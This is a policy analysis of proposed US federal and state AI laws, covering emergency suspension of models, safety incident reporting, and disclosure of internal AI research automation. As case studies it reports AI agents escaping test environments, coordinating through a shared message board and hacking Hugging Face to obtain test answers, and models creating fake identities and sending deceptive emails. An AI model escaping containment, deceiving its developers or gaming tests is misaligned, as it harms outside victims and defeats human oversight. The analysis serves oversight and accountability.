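| October 5 | The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice, and the model goes offline | Commerce asks a judge to suspend the model, which stays online |
| October 12 | | The judge agrees, and the model goes offline |
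| October 15 | Last day for the company to request a hearing | |
| November 14 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing | |
| November 19 | The provisional order runs out, and the Secretary issues a final order | |
| November 20 | The company sues | |
| February 17 | The final order runs out unless the Secretary renews it | |

Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed for an extra week. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken order could cost the company 45 days of sales before it reached a judge. Which is worse depends on how often officials are wrong. Letting the Secretary act first is the better choice if:

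(1 − w) × 7 × q × L > w × 45 × R

Here w is the chance that the Secretary is wrong, q is the daily chance of an attack while the model is available, L is the damage an attack would do, and R is what the company loses for each day the model is offline. The formula assumes that the judge always rules correctly.

If an attack had a 1% chance of happening each day and would cause $3 billion in damage, and a suspension cost the company $30 million a day in lost sales, the Secretary would have to be right about 87% of the time. If the damage were $300 billion, 6% would be enough. These figures somewhat overstate the case for waiting, because a company could get a mistaken order lifted before day 45, and many of its customers could switch to another model.

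For the worst disasters, it makes sense to let an official act before a judge does, but that doesn't justify keeping judges out for 45 days. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

### Does "imminent" come too late?

A model might be capable of helping with a devastating attack for months before anyone hears of a plot. If "imminent" means an attack is about to happen, officials may find out too late to stop it. Lieu's shutdown order would come even later, since it depends on a catastrophic incident.

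The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the word "imminent" suggests. The term means "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model would qualify as soon as that chance existed, even if nobody was planning an attack. A judge might reject this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. The sponsors should settle the question in the text, since a company and the Secretary could reasonably disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

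The June case is a good argument against setting the threshold too low. Anthropic warned that a standard allowing a model to be recalled over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. At the other extreme, Baker Botts pointed out that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A company could cite that record to argue that the next incident won't cause such harm either.

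One solution is to set a higher threshold for more severe orders. If there were evidence of a serious but distant risk, officials could require an extra safeguard or limit hacking help to verified customers. They could fully suspend a model only if the risk were imminent. Dario Amodei's November outline goes further than his company's October draft, because its safety thresholds would let officials block a model before a plot emerges.

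### Should it cover internal use?

A power to suspend only publicly released models would not have helped when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, because the agent was undergoing a company test at the time. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its release. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September letter to Senate leaders calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally (ARI, 2026).

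Section 8 covers internal use of a suspended model. Unless the order makes an exception, it also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could make small changes to the model and keep operating it under a new name.

A complete ban on internal use would prevent engineers from running the model to find out what was wrong or test a repair. The Secretary could exempt such work by restricting the model only for particular purposes, but section 8 doesn't require an exemption. An automatic exemption for repairs and safety tests in a secure setting would be sensible.

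Stopping development is also costly. If a company rents 100,000 chips for a training run at $2 an hour each, an order that leaves them idle wastes $4.8 million a day. Most companies could switch the chips to other work, so losing time against competitors would probably hurt them more.

### Should one official hold the power?

Speed is the best argument for giving one person the power to suspend a model. If a model is helping attackers break into electric utilities, waiting days for a committee to meet gives them more time to do damage.

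The June suspension shows the risks of this power. Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review license applications. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and was suing the Pentagon over its response. There is no proof that this dispute led to the order, but people will suspect a connection when one department acts in secret against a company the administration is fighting. Carson accepted that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations but wanted those decisions protected from "impulse and political favoritism," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

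The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give reasons, publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. But the decision would still be the Secretary's alone. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who should know the most about the model, but the Under Secretary couldn't stop an order.

A Secretary might also refuse to act when a model is dangerous, perhaps because the president opposes regulation or a suspension would alarm investors. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to respond to an auditor's referral. It also stops other officials from intervening on the same grounds, so an agency with evidence of an attack could only try to persuade the Secretary. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make inaction harder to hide.

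President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate. If Congress passes nothing, a future Secretary could still try to use export controls as Lutnick did, with no hearing and no deadline. AI companies therefore have a good reason to want a law, even one that gives the government a power they would prefer it didn't have.

### Can anyone recall a model whose weights are public?

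A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. The order could make the developer remove its own download page, but it wouldn't bind someone unconnected to the developer who already had a copy.

The availability of open-weight models limits what a suspension can achieve, even for closed models. While Fable was offline, anyone could still use Kimi K2.7 to find the flaws described in the Amazon report. The four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If they did, the suspension inconvenienced Anthropic's customers without taking much away from attackers. A suspension would be more useful against a model that was much more capable than any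 model people could download.

If Lieu's "technical capability" to shut down a model had to cover every copy, no open-weight developer could comply, and the law would in effect ban publishing the weights of any covered model. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled, but other copies of a dangerous open model would have stayed in circulation.

The government has to decide whether to block an open-weight release before the weights are published. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to report on that risk no later than the release. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary could block only the publication of the weights, and the company could keep selling access through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off.

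## Reporting safety incidents

Officials can respond to a dangerous model only if they know something has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents," and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. California officials concluded that the only one of these laws in force did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

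### What a report is for

A quick report lets officials warn others. If thieves steal one company's model weights, its competitors can look for the same intruder. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collects reports of cyberattacks. Chris Butera of CISA says "one organization's detection is another's protection," according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

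Reports also help people learn why things go wrong. The Institute for Law & AI argues that AI companies understand their technology and its risks much better than governments do, and that mandatory reporting would narrow the gap. It adds that real incidents can help settle disagreements about how dangerous AI is. A report also creates a dated record that an attorney general can use to hold the company to account.

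These purposes can conflict. A warning has to go out within hours or days, before anyone is sure of the cause. Engineers also tend to explain their mistakes more fully if they don't expect to be fined for admitting them.

### Definitions and deadlines

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The FRONTIER Act has the same four categories but removes an important condition from two of them.

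| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as California | Same as California | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as California | Same as California | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
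| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same as California | Same as California | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
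| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Access only for staff who need to know |
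| First yearly summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | By January 1, 2028 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Not passed |

All four texts apply to every frontier developer, but the state penalties cover only large ones. The Illinois Senate GOP (2026) confirms the 72-hour deadline and both recipients in the Illinois law.

Because of the injury condition, if a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three state laws would require a report until the theft had led to a death or injury. By then the thieves might have been using the model for a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report the theft itself.

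The deception category is the only one in the state laws that doesn't depend on harm, but it has three conditions. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that falsifies its activity logs while copying itself to an outside server probably qualifies, but one that falsely claims to have finished a spreadsheet doesn't.

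The state laws cover hardly any near misses. If an engineer notices a model leaving its test environment and disconnects it before anyone is hurt, the company has to report the event only if the model used deception. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of these cases under "loss of control," but the House text doesn't define the phrase.

The four texts also differ on when the reporting period starts. In California, a company has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and it could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. In the other three, the 72 hours start when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The June draft of the federal bill also allowed 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but the sponsors later cut this to 72 hours. None of these periods starts while a company is unaware of an incident, so poor monitoring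 delays the duty to report.

The reports can be very short. The state laws require little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and, in the wording of AGORA's copy of SB 53, "a short and plain statement." None of the four texts expressly requires the company to explain the cause or what it has fixed, and amended reports are optional. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation. Without such a rule, officials could use the reports as warnings but would learn little from them about causes.

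### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Nolan reported that OpenAI researchers traced the trouble back to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial solutions and divided up the work. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

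- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. It had already informed law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, going by the dates in aicentral, in *Thinking Outside the Box*. The two companies had each detected the activity separately.
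- **July 29:** Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal, according to Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.
- **Early August:** OpenAI's researchers described the message board at a security conference in Las Vegas.
- **August 10:** California officials discussed the breach at a legislative hearing.

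Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

Hugging Face spent at least five days dealing with an attacker it couldn't identify. A report to a state agency might not have helped, because the reporting rules in the four texts don't require the developer to tell the victim.

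### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Going through the categories shows why:

- **Model weights:** The agents took test answers. No public account describes them stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.
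- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** This probably requires damage on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the known damage was far smaller.
- **Loss of control:** OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this caused no death or injury, so it counts only under the FRONTIER Act.
- **Deception:** This is the closest call under state law. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of the company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. An attack without human oversight is also one of the listed causes of catastrophic risk. But it isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI, as opposed to escaping while nobody was watching.

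The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws. Snow's answer is probably right for SB 53, but a prosecutor could reasonably argue otherwise based on the deception category.

The next table shows the deadlines that would have applied if every text had been in force that July. OpenAI must have known enough by July 21, when it made its announcement, so these are the latest possible deadlines.

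| Text | Report due? | Latest deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | August 5, if deception applied | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | July 24, if deception applied | New York's AI office |
| SB 315 | Probably not | July 24, if deception applied | Illinois emergency agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | July 24 | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opted in |

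The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because the breach posed no obvious danger to life.

If OpenAI had found the message board in June, before the attack, a report could have warned other companies that agents might coordinate this way. The three state laws would probably not have required such a report. Even under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have argued that it still had control of the agents, since they had not yet left its systems.

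### Other agent incidents in 2026

In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose a breach of this kind, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model got into an unnamed company's service and made unauthorized changes, according to Nolan. A testing contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same type of mistake Anthropic had reported a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped its test environment.

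A mistake like this might not count as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could say that the model did what the testers had asked, but to the wrong target. The company whose service the model changed would see little difference between that and a loss of control. Congress could avoid the argument by requiring a report whenever a model enters somebody else's systems without permission, whatever the reason.

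Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its July tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. It considers the actions a few connected behaviors rather than 19 separate incidents. It doesn't fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

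In these tests, an outside evaluator was the first to know. The four texts put the duty to report on developers, so an evaluator would have none, but it could report through the same channel as any member of the public.

### What companies have filed and disclosed

California has a working channel for confidential reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. No state has published a critical safety incident report or a count of them. Because the reports are confidential, companies may have filed some without the public knowing. California's first yearly summary, due from January 1, 2027, should give the first indication of whether they have.

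Nearly everything the public knows about safety incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that, less than a month after the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating before releasing the model and said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. OpenAI also asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

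The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, but the disclosures are weak evidence that voluntary reporting works. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI was unlikely to be able to keep its role secret. Anthropic and Meta came forward while the industry was under scrutiny. A company could much more easily hide an incident that had no outside victim.

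### Proposals in Congress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the breach by proposing model-containment language for the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. Saxena reported that by September 17 the House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a hearing in November instead.

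The July text lists nine topics for a developer's safety framework, including protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but doesn't include keeping a model isolated during tests. A containment rule could fill this gap by requiring developers to check that a test environment has no route to the internet, monitor it continuously and be able to stop the test quickly. Such a rule might have prevented the breach, while a reporting rule could only have revealed it.

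Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July bill already covers loss of control even when no one is injured, so the most valuable additions would be coverage of near misses, a definition of "loss of control" and a follow-up report on causes.

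Other bills take different approaches:

- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. It covers attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, as well as dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused an incident. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
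- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu, would allow 15 days. An emergency order under the bill would make a company preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.
- **S. 5601**, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, applies to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. They would have 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about anything that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

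Moran's bill is the best of these for catching near misses, since an attempt to evade oversight counts as an incident even if it fails. Its seven-day deadline is a little slow for a warning, but requiring a short first notice within 72 hours would fix that.

### Why companies might not report

A company that discovers an embarrassing incident has to weigh the damage from reporting it against the risk of being caught hiding it. If it sees a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine for one violation under SB 53's $1 million cap is $200,000, which it might well accept to avoid a scandal. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately. Hiding an incident for a year could then bring $365 million in fines, or an expected fine of $73 million.

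Fines don't help when staff fail to recognize an incident. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. AI companies might do better because they have fewer employees and more lawyers per incident, but a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is much harder to recognize than a patient's fall.

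Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment by handling near misses separately from accidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses and mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

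AI law could copy this division. A company would have 72 hours to report that its model weights had been stolen or that its model had entered someone else's systems, and would face heavy fines for hiding either. It could report lesser failures confidentially, without being fined for what it admitted. The four texts instead set much the same rules for a reportable incident whether it was a disaster or a near miss, and they give companies little reason to report anything else voluntarily.

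### Too many reports

A very broad definition of a safety incident could leave officials with too many trivial reports to review. Suppose a company's agents perform ten million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in one task per million. If each case counted as a loss of control, the company would file 3,650 reports a year. At two working days per report, reviewing that one company's reports would take about 30 full-time staff. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every developer's reports, but it authorizes no money for the office.

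Settling such questions can take years, as it has in federal cybersecurity law. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, and industry objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other federal rules. The final rule was still awaiting White House approval in mid-November 2026, according to MeriTalk. The FRONTIER Act gives its new office only 180 days to set up a reporting channel. Congress could help by settling the definition in the bill itself and letting companies report minor events in a quarterly batch.

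### Secrecy and duplicate filings

Some secrecy is necessary because a report might describe a security hole that the company hasn't fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to report. But the four texts don't require officials to warn other developers, even without naming the company that reported the incident. California's emergency office may share reports with lawmakers, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

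The yearly summaries will come too late to serve as warnings. If a company reports an incident to Illinois on January 10, 2027, the state's first summary might not appear until January 1, 2029. The summaries must also be anonymous, which works better for thousands of pilots than for about five large AI companies. Anybody who follows the news could guess which developer's agents had broken into a site that hosts AI models. To protect the company, officials may leave out details that others could learn from. It would be better to send all frontier developers a prompt technical alert, then publish an account once the company has fixed the problem.

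From January 2027, a developer may have to report one incident to four state offices, two of them in Illinois. But the three states' definitions of an incident are practically identical, as is the information they require, so one short document sent within 72 hours should satisfy all four offices.

The state laws also allow federal reports to replace state ones. California and New York can accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a company that then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. The New York State Senate text would still require companies to send the state a copy at the same time. The Illinois General Assembly text is stricter and accepts a federal rule only if it also requires comparable independent audits. If the FRONTIER Act passed and left these laws in force, its broader definition and 72-hour deadline should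 satisfy California and New York. Illinois would have to decide whether the federal audits, which check compliance with a company's framework, cover enough of its incident reporting.

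## Reporting training runs, capabilities and internal use

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. In 2023 the Biden administration tried to learn about frontier models earlier, while companies were still training them. That attempt ended in 2025, but California now requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use in-house. Several proposals would make companies disclose how much of their research is done by AI.

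### Why ask before anything goes wrong

Early notice gives officials time to prepare. If they know in March that a company will finish a much more capable model in August, they can find testers with security clearances and warn the operators of power grids. A transparency report published on release day doesn't give them that time.

Companies usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as with the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Staff may give an in-house model access to source code and training clusters that no customer's model would get. But release reports don't cover this period of internal use. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company could use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

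People worry most about developers using AI internally for AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law that it already sees "early signs" of this. Outsiders can't tell whether it will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, because the evidence is in internal systems that developers have reasons to keep private.

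A simple model shows why officials might want to follow the trend. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the research work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at the old pace. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI works ten times as fast as people, research runs about 1.3 times as fast when AI does 26% of the work, 1.8 times as fast at 50%, and 5.3 times as fast at 90%. Most of the speedup comes after AI has taken over half the work, so a government that waits until it notices the effects may have little time to respond.

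### The 2023 reporting duties

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In practice, the compute thresholds decided who had to report. Companies had to tell the government about:

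- **Training:** what they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held them, and how the company secured them.
- **Red-team tests**, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model or make it misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

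The third duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted," so a company that had never tested for biological weapons had no results to send. The same section of the order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them.

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024):

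1. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it had worked on a covered model or planned to do so in the next six months.
2. If it had, BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. In later quarters, the company would report only changes, or confirm that there were none.
4. A company that no longer met the thresholds would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports without any changes, which would take 21 months.

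Under this schedule, a company planning to start a training run on September 1, 2025 would have included it in its report for the quarter ending March 31, so officials would have known about the run months in advance.

### A defense production law applied to chatbots

Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government make sure industry can supply national defense. The act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of what US industry can do.

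BIS argued that because military suppliers were building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, the government needed to know who was making the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and how easily an enemy could sabotage them. BIS also wanted to know about the models' dangerous abilities so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

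The president's power under the Act depends on the definition of "national defense," as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security and "any directly related activity," along with some emergency preparedness. A survey of who makes large models and where they keep the weights fits this definition fairly well. Requiring permanent quarterly reports on safety tests from a company that sells nothing to the military is harder to justify, although the biological weapons results have an obvious link to homeland security. No court appears to have settled how far the definition extends.

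In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS had not finished its rule, and the reporting duties had lasted less than 15 months. A later president could revive them with a new order if Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force, but a successor could revoke them just as easily.

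### Summaries of internal risk

California's SB 53 covers internal use because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and explains to the office in writing.

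The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty for large frontier developers. The House text sets a three-month schedule unless the Under Secretary for AI Security agrees to a different one. The bill would require a summary of "an assessment," while California requires a summary of "any assessment." A company that had made no assessment could therefore argue that it had nothing to submit to California, though it would then have trouble showing that it was following its own safety framework, which must cover internal use.

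Neither text specifies what a summary must contain. A company could write two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low, without saying what the model does or how many people supervise it. California's summaries are confidential, and the state does not appear to have published anything about those it has received since January 2026.

### Disclosing how much AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants companies to report facts about their research as well as their own judgment of the risk. In October 2026 it proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had set out a detailed scheme that August. The scheme borrows from the rules for public companies, which file financial reports every quarter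 and announce major events within days.

Developers would file quarterly figures on how far they had automated their research. If a material change happened between filings, they would have to report it within four business days of discovering it. A company that discovered such a change on Friday, March 5, 2027, would have until Thursday, March 11.

Companies would have to report figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI systems working on their own. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures. Companies would also report whether people could still properly oversee the work. ARI's test includes whether staff can step in before the company uses an AI system's output, and whether they have enough time and information to check it.

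Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. The full text will determine what companies would have to disclose.

| | BIS rule (2024) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's August plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers above the compute thresholds | Large frontier developers | Large and very large frontier developers | Developers above 10^26 operations that spend $100 million a year on training |
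| Subject | Training plans, security, test results | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Automation of AI research |
| How often | Quarterly | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change |
| Status | Abandoned | In force | Not passed | Proposal |

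### What a report might look like

Companies already publish some of these figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A quarterly filing could combine such figures with others that companies rarely publish. The last three entries here are invented.

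| Measure | Entry | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development led by AI | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Ask people to rate a sample of the same work |
| Code written by AI | Over 90% in September | Records of code changes |
| Research computing used by AI systems working on their own | 35% | Logs from the computing clusters |
| AI-written changes that a person examined | 20%, for five minutes each | Review logs |
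| Strongest model in internal use | In use since June 3, not yet released | Access records |

The code figure is the easiest to check, but officials will soon learn very little from it because it is already close to 100%. The research figure has more room to rise and is closer to what officials need to know. But Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models, and another company might define "led" quite differently. Computing logs are harder to dispute, though officials could still draw the wrong conclusions from them, because an AI system that chooses which experiments to run may matter a great deal while using very few chips.

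The rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. With quarterly filings alone, officials would have received figures for the periods ending in March and June, but would not have received the August figure until after September 30. If the rules had counted every five-point rise as a material change, officials would have received a report roughly every five weeks, assuming a steady increase.

The figures on human review need the most care. A filing should include the time spent per change as well as the percentage of changes reviewed. Suppose 20 engineers each spend 20 hours a week checking AI-written changes, or 400 hours in all. They would have six minutes for each change if there were 4,000 a week, but only 36 seconds if there were 40,000. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that people had examined every change.

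### Whistleblowers

Officials can't easily tell when a confidential report is false or missing, but some employees can. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

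The protection does not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Much of what might alarm the engineer, such as a company handing most of its research to AI, is legal.

The June draft of the federal bill would have established whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The July text has no such section. It lets members of the public, including employees, report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee who does so could still risk their career. The office must review every report from a developer, while the Under Secretary only "may" review reports from the public.

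The July text is also weak on false reports. Its ban on false statements covers the transparency reports that accompany a release but not the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Federal criminal law already prohibits lying to an agency about something material, but prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to release reports.

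In 2025, Anthropic proposed requiring companies to describe their whistleblower procedures and protections against retaliation. This would help employees compare companies, but a right to sue would help someone who has just lost a job much more than a published policy would. ARI's proposal would protect whistleblowers by law and let their disclosures trigger a government examination.

Whistleblowers are most useful when company reports contain specific facts. If a company reports that AI systems use 35% of its research computing, an engineer who can see that they use 70% has evidence that the report is false. An employee who disagrees with a vaguer statement, such as that risks "remain low," can offer only a differing opinion.

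### Keeping the reports secret

These reports would be valuable to spies and competitors. The 2024 rule would have gathered companies' training plans and their security measures for model weights in one place, and BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive." Even a single figure, such as the share of its computing power a company uses for automated research, could reveal its strategy.

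The risk of a leak depends on how much detail officials collect and how many people hold copies. The FRONTIER Act would limit access within the Under Secretary's office, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports. If ten developers filed four times a year and 20 states opted in, the government would send out 800 copies a year, and a hacker could get the reports by breaking into any one of the 20 offices. Letting state officials read the reports on a federal system would be safer.

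The bill also expressly exempts the independent verifiers' assessments from public records requests, but not the internal-risk summaries. Existing protections in law for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover much of what the summaries contain, though the sponsors could easily settle the question by adding an exemption.

Too much secrecy is also a problem, because outside researchers couldn't check the government's conclusions. As a compromise, ARI proposes keeping most of each filing confidential, publishing a summary of the part on safety and human oversight, and having the government release combined figures for the industry.

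### Could officials use what they receive?

Reading the reports would not take many people. If companies filed forty a year and each took one analyst two weeks, the work would require fewer than two full-time analysts. It would be harder to find analysts who can tell when a figure looks wrong and can get answers from the company.

CAISI is the obvious office to receive these reports. OpenAI's blueprint would have it measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget, and the authority to advise senior officials directly. CAISI also lacks formal authorization from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*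 noted, so a future administration could close it after companies had sent it their secrets.

Officials also need the power to act on a worrying report. SB 53 doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services order a company to slow down or add supervision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that reported a jump in automated research from 26% to 90%, with no sign of immediate danger, would probably face an extra assessment at most.

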